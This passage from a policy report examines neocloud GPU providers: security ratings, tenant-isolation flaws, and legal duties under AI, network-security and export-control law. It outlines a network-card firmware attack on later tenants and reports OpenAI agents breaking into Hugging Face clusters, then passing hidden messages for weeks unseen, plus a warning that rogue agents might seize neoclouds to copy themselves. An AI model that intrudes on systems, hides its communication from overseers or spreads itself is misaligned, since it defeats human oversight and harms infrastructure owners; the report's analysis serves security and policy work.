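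Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, may become the hardest large job to trace. Most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately with slightly outdated copies of the model. In INTELLECT-2's training, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. If developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning, small sellers could supply a larger share of it than they can of conventional training.

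Fine-tuning and everyday use would almost always fall below the threshold. Covenant-72B's developers fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3 per cent as many as in its original training, and a single server with eight H100s could do that in a little over three weeks. The finished model takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the same server could run it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover Marin would also cover every seller with about 800 H100s, but it still wouldn't cover that server.

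## How do neocloud security and compliance compare with the hyperscalers'?

The hyperscalers are far ahead of the neoclouds in US government approvals, but the gap is less consistent in tests of GPU clusters. CoreWeave and Nebius ranked above Azure and Google Cloud in the best-known independent ratings in September 2026. Some smaller neoclouds did much worse, and a few let one customer see information about another. A frontier lab that rents a whole cluster avoids many of these weaknesses, but it must still trust the operator with the network and the landlord with the building.

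### What the certificates test

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. The company first describes the system it wants the auditor to examine. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. The auditor reviews records and samples of the company's work, but does not normally try to break into the system.

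A SOC 2 report may exclude the controls of a company's suppliers and list only what the company expects those suppliers to do. A neocloud that leases its data centres could therefore have a clean report from an auditor who never checked the guards and locks. To learn about those, a customer would need the landlord's own report.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The certifying body checks that a company has assessed its risks and chosen controls to reduce them, and that it keeps both under review. Each certificate lists the services and sites it covers, so it may not include a data centre that opened last month. CoreWeave is expanding rapidly, so the date and scope of its certificates are especially important.

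The large providers differ little on SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. CoreWeave lists both in its annual report, and the three hyperscalers hold both for many services. Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe also advertise SOC 2 reports.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services that handle unclassified federal data, is more demanding. An independent assessor usually tests the service against a detailed set of controls, and the provider must keep reporting on its security afterwards. FedRAMP's public register lists each cloud service separately, so approval of one product does not cover everything the company sells.

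The US defence department adds its own impact levels. IL2 covers public and other low-risk information, IL4 and IL5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data classified up to secret. Top-secret work falls outside this scale and needs separate approval.

Even these approvals can rest on incomplete evidence. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a large Microsoft government cloud although its reviewers had complained in 2024 about poor security documentation and could not vouch for the service. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. So a hyperscaler's longer list of approvals is good evidence that it has experience with government rules, but weaker evidence that outsiders have understood how its systems work.

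### Government approvals and actual contracts

CoreWeave planned to do federal work but had not announced FedRAMP approval by mid-2026. CoreWeave (2025) said in October 2025 that it would seek FedRAMP and other authorisations, and its website still described this as a plan in May 2026. Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026) reported that no neocloud held a FedRAMP authorisation. Spheron sells GPU capacity and has an interest in how buyers see its rivals, but its report is consistent with CoreWeave's statements.

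The table combines this with SemiAnalysis's latest ClusterMAX ratings, which run from Platinum through Gold, Silver and Bronze to two lower tiers. A dash means that SemiAnalysis's summary of its results does not list a tier for that provider.

| Provider | US government approval | ClusterMAX tier, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Seeking FedRAMP approval (mid-2026) | Platinum |
| Nebius | No FedRAMP approval (mid-2026) | Platinum |
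| Lambda | No FedRAMP approval (mid-2026) | Silver |
| Crusoe | No FedRAMP approval (mid-2026) | Bronze |
| Nscale | No FedRAMP approval (mid-2026) | — |
| AWS | FedRAMP; some services up to IL6 | — |
| Azure | FedRAMP; some services up to IL6 | Silver |
| Google Cloud | FedRAMP; some services up to IL6 | Gold |

CoreWeave's position could change quickly because FedRAMP has introduced a faster process called 20x. In November 2026, the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full version at Class C, the class closest to the old "moderate" level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that FedRAMP expects more approvals to follow.

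The hyperscalers also hold government contracts for classified work. In December 2022 the US defence department awarded its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It covers work at every level from unclassified to top secret.

CoreWeave's most prominent move into classified work is a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos, announced on 30 July 2026. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's cloud is to run in data centres accredited as SCIFs, secure facilities for highly classified intelligence. But accrediting a building does not authorise the cloud software inside it. Leidos will help with accreditation, and CoreWeave's chief operating officer described what the companies "intend" to do, according to *CoreWeave Shares Jump 11% as Leidos Partnership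 Opens Door* (International Business Times Australia). The announcement names the intelligence agencies and the defence department as intended customers but no specific contract. CoreWeave has also joined the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, though joining does not mean it has won a contract.

In January 2025, the Israel Innovation Authority chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer for researchers and companies. The award shows that a government trusted Nebius with a civilian system, but not whether the company could handle classified American data.

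### Separating tenants on bare metal

A tenant that rents bare metal gets the whole server, often with full administrator rights. No other customer runs software on the machine at the same time, which removes a common route of attack. But the tenant usually still shares a network with other customers, and one of them may have used the same machine the week before.

Many neoclouds separate their tenants with a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer inside the server's network card. It has its own processor, memory and operating system. The operator uses it to control which other machines the server can reach, so the tenant should be able to use the network but not change the card's rules.

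Nvidia's BlueField cards don't fully enforce this separation by default. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, explain that the default setting treats the server's administrator as trustworthy. That administrator is an employee in a company's own data centre, but in a bare-metal cloud it is often the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrict. Operators can switch to a "zero-trust" mode that blocks access from the server. In an initial check of a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where this access was open.

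An attacker could use that path to harm the next tenant:

1. The attacker rents the server and uses its administrator rights to alter the software on the network card.
2. The rental ends, and the operator erases the disks and reinstalls the server's operating system.
3. The altered software stays on the card, because reinstalling the server does not touch it.
4. The next tenant sends its data through a card that the attacker has tampered with.

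The operator therefore has to erase the disks and reinstall the card's software and firmware between tenants. It also has to check the management controller, a separate chip that lets staff restart or reinstall a server remotely, and revoke the previous tenant's access keys. Otherwise a machine that looks clean can still contain the previous tenant's changes or accept their keys.

These duties usually divide as follows, though the contract can move some of them:

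| Party | Usual duties | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Guards, locks, cameras and visitor records | Servers, drives and cables |
| Operator | Network separation, firmware, management controllers and wiping | A tenant's traffic, or control of its machines |
| Tenant | Operating system, user accounts, encryption keys and its own software | The tenant's data and model weights |

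In a managed cluster, the operator also installs the operating system and the software that schedules jobs. This saves the tenant work but gives the operator's staff more access. Nanos and colleagues say frontier labs generally choose bare metal and limit the operator to read-only access to their systems.

### What SemiAnalysis found

SemiAnalysis bases its ClusterMAX tiers on ten categories, one of which is security, so a tier is not a security grade. Crusoe's fall to Bronze in September 2026 may have had causes other than security. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) covers 77 providers and draws on interviews with more than 200 users. Only 19 neoclouds reached Bronze or above.

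SemiAnalysis tests clusters in three stages. An audit takes a few minutes and mainly checks whether the cluster's software is recent enough to include fixes for known flaws. Performance tests take hours, and reliability tests, which include simulated hardware failures, take days. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. Those providers were about a third of the ones it later rated, so many of the lower ratings are probably based on lighter checks and interviews.

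The testers used publicly known weaknesses, yet some of the results were serious. They come from different providers, most of them unnamed.

| Weakness | What the testers could do |
|---|---|
| One key gave access to all monitoring data | Read usage records of every tenant, including a national intelligence agency |
| Wrong security keys on the internal network | See 532 machine names and connections, including other customers' |
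| Old software for running containers | Escape from a container and take control of the virtual machine around it |
| Shared control software that was over two years out of date | Run code on another tenant's machines |

The last case is the most worrying. The testers built a working attack in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. One of the real tenants on the same system sold access to AI models. An attacker could have read that tenant's customers' prompts and might have changed the answers they received. If a customer used a coding assistant that ran commands automatically, the changed answers could have made it run the attacker's commands. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months.

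Monitoring data are less sensitive than model weights but can still be revealing. The testers could see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, the names of projects and the number of requests to some models. A competitor might be able to work out from such data when a frontier lab began a large training run.

SemiAnalysis has named few of the companies. In an April 2026 update, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang reported that the Vietnamese provider FPT and the UK-based Ori had misconfigured the keys that separate tenants on their internal networks. Naming companies helps buyers, but one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about such a finding.

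Hyperscalers failed some checks too. Azure passed four software checks that an unnamed Bronze provider failed completely, but Azure's Nvidia driver was too old in other environments. Hyperscalers and neoclouds may differ more in how quickly they learn of new flaws. Azure and Google pay outsiders $100,000 or more for reporting the most serious ones. Together was the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues knew to pay any reward. Few of the neoclouds they tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of those without one updated their software monthly or less often.

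These results don't apply directly to a frontier lab's cluster. ClusterMAX ranks managed clusters, whereas the labs mostly rent bare metal, and SemiAnalysis does not directly test how well a data centre keeps out intruders. Providers also know who the tester is when they hand over a cluster. One admitted skipping a security setting in its rush to supply the machines. Providers might do the same when supplying paying customers during a GPU shortage.

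### Can buyers trust the ratings?

SemiAnalysis advises lenders and sells data on neoclouds to investors, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that no client's payments depend on the ratings. Outsiders cannot verify this, because SemiAnalysis does not publish what each rated company pays it.

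The rated companies and their suppliers also use ClusterMAX for publicity. Supermicro, which sells servers to neoclouds, endorses it on SemiAnalysis's *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* page. In September 2026 CoreWeave announced that it was the only provider to earn Platinum in all three full rounds, and the announcement included praise from SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel. The claim is true, but the announcement didn't mention that Nebius had just reached Platinum too.

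SemiAnalysis also mixes technical and commercial success when it explains Nebius's promotion, citing the high prices Nebius can charge and its "strong business decisions". A customer worried about security would want to know how Nebius did in that category alone.

The security findings are more trustworthy than the tiers because SemiAnalysis describes how it obtained them and providers confirmed fixes. A large customer's experience also supports them. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. He had found only one, which he did not name, that he would consider for his customers' workloads, according to Asianet Newsable. Databricks had chosen Nebius for its own AI research, but research and customers' data may need different protection.

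### Disclosed incidents

The best-documented breaches are at hyperscalers. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read officials' email, including about 60,000 messages from the State Department. A US government review board later called the intrusion preventable. In the 2019 theft of Capital One's data from AWS, the attacker got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured.

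Neoclouds have disclosed far fewer security incidents than the hyperscalers, and Nebius has reported no material incident, but this is weak evidence that neoclouds are safer. They are younger and have far fewer customers, and a private company may have no duty to announce a breach publicly. The exposure of the intelligence agency's records would probably have stayed unknown if SemiAnalysis had not found them, and the public still doesn't know which provider was responsible.

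An attack in July 2026 has increased concern about AI systems breaking into computer systems. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator control of several clusters managed with Kubernetes, software that many neoclouds also use. Nanos and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no rule on the affected cluster to reject containers with dangerous privileges.

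Hugging Face is not a neocloud, but the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned in September that rogue agents might next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, as quoted by Nanos and colleagues. Such agents would want the GPUs and wouldn't need to steal any data, so certificates that focus on customer data may give too little weight to this risk.

### How the standards compare with RAND's security levels

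*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional working for weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
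| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's highest-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 don't grade companies by which attackers they could resist, as RAND's levels do. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one could resist a criminal gang and the other only an amateur. FedRAMP and the defence impact levels are graded by the sensitivity of the data, which is closer to RAND's approach but still doesn't establish that a particular attacker would fail. No certificate can therefore be converted into a RAND level.

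The tests allow a rough comparison at the low end of RAND's scale. SemiAnalysis used publicly known flaws to reach a second tenant at one provider in an afternoon. RAND's SL2 assumes an attacker with weeks and $10,000, so weights stored unencrypted on that shared system would have fallen short of SL2. The result can't be extended to a lab's separate bare-metal cluster, but it shows that a tenant can infer little about a provider's security from the fact that it is operating.

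For SL3 and above, the lab and the operator have to work together. A lab can limit which staff can copy the weights and keep the encryption keys itself. Recent Nvidia chips also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while in use and makes it harder for the operator to read the weights. But the lab can't replace the locks in a leased building or inspect every network card. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged SL5 to be out of reach for any AI company without years of work and help from national security agencies. Hyperscalers would therefore not meet it just by holding an IL6 approval.

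### Are young firms weaker?

Neoclouds have had less time to build security teams, and they are opening sites quickly. The misconfigured networks and neglected updates are mistakes an experienced operator should catch. CoreWeave's weaknesses in accounting controls don't show that its clusters are insecure.

Supporters of neoclouds can reply that a cluster with one tenant and few services gives attackers fewer ways in. A hyperscaler runs hundreds of services, and the stolen Microsoft key shows how a flaw in a shared login system can affect many customers at once. A lab that rents bare metal can also run its own software instead of the operator's. This argument is strongest for a long contract on new machines, because no other customer shares the servers or has used them before.

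A lab with a single-tenant cluster still faces risks from the operator's staff and management network, and from the landlord's building. The internal network can also connect the lab to other customers if the operator sets the wrong keys. A dedicated cluster is safer than a shared one at the same neocloud, but not necessarily than a dedicated cluster at a hyperscaler, which can offer the same isolation with a larger security team.

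The labs' own controls are also less reliable than the reply assumes. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal software server on 12 May 2026, and OpenAI did not discover this until 4 July. The agents set up a new channel four days later. If a lab can miss this activity in its own systems for more than seven weeks, an operator with read-only access is unlikely to catch it either. Giving the operator more access might help it notice an intrusion, but would also give a dishonest employee or a hacker at the neocloud another way to reach the weights.

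## Which legal duties already fall on owners, operators and tenants?

Laws on frontier AI place nearly all their duties on the company that develops a model, so they normally don't cover a neocloud that only rents out chips. Neoclouds are subject to network-security law, sanctions and export controls, which deal with who the customer is and whether the service is secure, and hardly at all with what a model can do. The largest recent change is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It makes operators outside the United States responsible for how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, but it doesn't cover clusters inside the United States.

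### Laws that name the developer

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", which Article 3 defines as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A neocloud that rents a cluster to a lab is not the provider, because it neither develops the model nor places it on the market.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A training run of that size needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, a tenth of the number needed for 10²⁶ operations. Many neocloud sites could host such a run,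 and hosting it would not place any of these duties on the neocloud.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was ten times the $500 million threshold, but SB 53 doesn't cover a company unless it has at least begun to train a model above the compute threshold.

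New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on developers.

These laws can still affect a neocloud through its contracts. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" as well as the model. A lab that rents its cluster can do this only with the operator's help, so it has good reason to write security terms into the contract. If the operator breaks those terms, the lab can claim damages, but under these rules the European Commission can fine only the lab.

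### What would make a neocloud a developer?

The table applies the EU and Californian definitions to things a neocloud might do.

| Activity | Model provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out GPUs | No | No |
| Running another company's open model for customers | Usually not | No |
| Light fine-tuning of someone else's model | Usually not | No |
| Modifying a model with over a third of its original training compute | Yes, under the Commission's guidelines | Only if the neocloud itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations |
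| Training and releasing its own general-purpose model | Yes | Only above 10²⁶ operations |

The one-third test comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning, like that of Covenant-72B, is far below it.

A neocloud could also become a provider in the EU without training a model. It would meet the definition if it paid another company to develop a model and sold that model under its own brand. Under the guidelines, a company can also count as the provider if it builds a product for the EU market on a model whose developer has clearly excluded that market.

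A company that both trains models and rents out clusters has developer duties only for its own models. SpaceX has these duties for Grok, but not for any models Anthropic trains on Colossus 1.

### Network security and sanctions

The EU's main network-security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, explicitly covers cloud and data-centre providers, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that notice.

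For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant, as does a suspected attack that compromises customers' data and affects enough users. A tenant's dangerous training run would not count if the cluster worked normally.

The directive defines cloud computing as remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". An operator that gives one lab a whole cluster for five years could argue that the cluster is neither elastic nor shared. This argument would rarely help, because most neoclouds also sell ordinary cloud services and many would count as data-centre providers anyway. A landlord that leases out an empty powered building has a better case that the directive doesn't cover it, but it may still have to report energy and water use under a separate EU rule for data centres of 500 kW or more.

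Sanctions apply to both operators and tenants. American companies may not serve anyone whose property the US Treasury has blocked, and the Treasury can fine a company that didn't know who its customer was. In October 2025 the EU restricted sales of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. But sanctions depend on the customer's identity, so they don't stop an operator from serving a careless lab that no government has sanctioned.

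### When does renting a chip count as exporting it?

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. Renting time on a chip involves no such transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, advised in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing capacity. It repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

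The October 2023 rules, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rules didn't expressly address whether "for" included renting. Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips they couldn't buy, and exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply.

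BIS went a little further in May 2025, warning exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. It also advised them to look more closely at data centres above 10 MW. Ordinary commercial renting was largely unaffected.

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

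BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. For an H100:

989.5 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 15,832 units (in trillions)

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

That is a small cluster, which would use 1.1 to 1.5 MW at the power per GPU estimated for CoreWeave. National Law Review calculates that five Nvidia GB200 racks of 72 GPUs each would also exceed the limit. An operator must add up the access of all its restricted customers at a site, and across "linked data centres" that share work as a single system.

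The limit applies to how much computing capacity a company rents, not how long it rents it. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year without reaching the limit, but would exceed it by renting 1,000 for a week. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the 750 chips would complete about 9 × 10²⁴ operations over the year, nearly the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The table shows how BIS's reading of the rules applies to several cases. It assumes that no sanctions apply.

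| Remote use of advanced US chips | Licence needed since November 2026? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Texas | Not under this rule |
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 700 H100s at a large Norwegian site | No, if it is the only restricted customer |
| The same company uses most of a small Norwegian site | Probably, under the 2023 rule |
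| A French company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese one | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer uses 5,000 H100s in Norway only to recommend products | No, but the supplier must report it to BIS |

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts computing power that goes to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. The operator may therefore need to know about its tenant's customers as well as its tenant.

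### What the rule means for Nscale

The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so it covers the Norwegian and Icelandic sites where Nscale serves ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At $1.50 to $2.10 per GPU-hour, 758 H100s cost $10 million to $14 million a year. Hindustan Times put Nscale's deals with ByteDance and Tencent at $3 billion. Even spread over ten years, that would be $300 million a year, more than 20 times as much, though some of the capacity might be at sites the rule doesn't cover.

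The 90-day deadline for data centres that already provided this much access falls on 17 February 2027. Those that miss it may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nscale might be exempt for some of ByteDance's work, because the exemption for commercial recommendation systems could cover TikTok's video recommendations. It would not cover a chatbot, since BIS excludes any system that generates new content.

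### Who has to obtain the licence?

An operator can need a licence even if the chips never move, because BIS treats a switch from permitted to restricted use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement covers anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. American companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad.

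Divided ownership makes the licence requirement harder to apply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that "the owner, operator, or other party making the transfer" must obtain the licence. That could be a neocloud's SPV, which owns the chips, or its parent, which operates them. A lender that took over a foreign SPV could also become responsible. A landlord that supplies only the building probably isn't covered, because it neither owns the chips nor decides who uses them.

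Suppliers must also obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients that restricted use would need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

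These checks give BIS influence over neoclouds that have no business in the United States. For example, a neocloud in Europe that refuses to identify its customers may be unable to buy more Nvidia chips.

### Can BIS regulate renting without a new law?

BIS may lack the legal power for parts of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and BIS had previously said that computing services were none of these. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS can reply that the rule still controls the chips because it makes their lawful use depend on who benefits. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips and weakest when an operator signs a new customer for chips it already has.

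Even more contentiously, BIS now says the 2023 rule has always covered chips at a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with over 50 per cent of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The words "for an entity" can support BIS's interpretation, but operators had good reason to rely on BIS's earlier advice. They may find it hard to challenge the interpretation in court, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions.

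Nvidia has already indicated that it won't sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would settle most of the doubt. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. It could probably also let BIS regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Texas. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

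### Customer checks inside the United States

The Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for US cloud providers in January 2024. The proposal covered American neoclouds because they sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose.

Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would have been exempt, but providers would first have had to establish that a customer was American.

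The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's January 2021 order called for the identity checks, and President Biden's October 2023 order added the reports on AI training. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

To keep buying American chips, a neocloud in Norway may have to find out who ultimately owns its customers, but the same company has no such duty under the remote-access rule for its site in Texas.

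### Licences for moving and reselling chips

Exports of advanced GPUs to about 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. A Singapore company with no Chinese parent that buys chips for Malaysia now usually needs a licence.

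Recipients with an American parent are exempt in these five countries, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the destination and the number of chips. CoreWeave could therefore equip its planned Indonesian capacity without this licence. Australia's Firmus would probably need one for its Indonesian campus, unless BIS accepted an American tenant as the end user.

An owner that sells used GPUs from one Malaysian company to another has to consider the buyer's headquarters and intended use, even if the chips stay in the same building. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them from the rules.

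Export licences can also require customer checks. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to US users. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

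### Two abandoned designs

California came close to imposing duties on cluster operators in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on AI safety, defined a computing cluster as machines on a fast data-centre network that could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An operator would have had extra duties whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill:

1. Record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose.
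2. Assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.
3. Keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.
4. Be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

An operator that broke these rules would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Since that objection was about models, the veto is weak evidence against customer checks. SB 53, which California passed a year later, did not include those checks.

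The definition would have caught fewer clusters than it might seem:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = about 101,000 H100s

Such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40 per cent of its top speed. A cluster a third as large would fall outside the definition but could still finish in about three months. CoreWeave's sites averaged 29 MW in mid-2026, enough for perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, so most would probably have been too small to meet the definition, even with newer chips. Fast links between sites might have brought some within it.

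President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have controlled clusters by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide. It divided countries into tiers. Norway and Finland were among the close allies in the top tier, but Portugal, where Nscale operates at Sines, was not. Customers outside the most restricted countries could have received 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence.

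Large operators could have applied for a general authorisation, which would have required them to meet security standards and limit where they put their chips. An American company with the broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. This would have been an unusually direct way to make operators accept conditions, because a neocloud that broke them would have lost its easiest source of new chips.

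After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule, along with controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The new remote-access limit counts only computing power for restricted companies, while the old annual allowance applied to shipments for any customer. WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low" because it is less than half the old allowance, but this comparison is somewhat misleading given the difference in what they count.

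### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. No specialist neocloud was among the reported signatories. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

The accord still covers some companies with power over rented clusters. Google guarantees neoclouds' leases, Nvidia supplies their chips, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents out Colossus. But the accord would give an auditor of Anthropic no right to inspect Fluidstack's machines at River Bend without Fluidstack's consent.

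### The duties compared

The penalties below are the usual maximums, and the US export and sanctions figures rise with inflation. Deliberate violations of those two sets of rules can also bring criminal fines of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

| Duty | Party named | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Gap for rented clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: document models; manage systemic risk | Provider of the model | EU sale; further duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The host is not the provider |
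| SB 53: publish a safety framework; report incidents | Frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations; some duties also need over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No duties for a company that only rents out chips |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027: similar duties | Large frontier developer | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as SB 53 |
| NIS2: secure the service; report incidents | Cloud or data-centre provider | Usually 50 staff or €10 million in turnover | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Ignores what tenants train |
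| US sanctions: refuse blocked customers | Any US person | Serving a blocked person | About $378,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is higher | Ignores dangerous work by other customers |
| US remote-access rule: obtain a licence | Supplier, owner or operator | Over 12 million units for restricted companies | About $375,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is higher | Excludes data centres in the United States |
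| US chip exports: obtain a licence | Exporter or reseller | Destination, buyer's parent or intended use | Same as the remote-access rule | Doesn't cover resale within the United States to most buyers |
| White House accord: controls and audits | Six signatories | Signature | None | No specialist neocloud reported as signing |

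## Where could new obligations on neocloud-hosted clusters be placed?

No single company could carry out every duty a government might attach to a rented cluster. The operator is best placed to register the cluster and identify the company that rents it. The lab knows much more about its models, so it is best placed to protect the weights and to report large training runs and incidents. The lab can also stop a run most precisely, but the operator would be a useful backup if the lab refused or had lost control of its systems.

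### Compute providers as intermediaries

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers. They suggested four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
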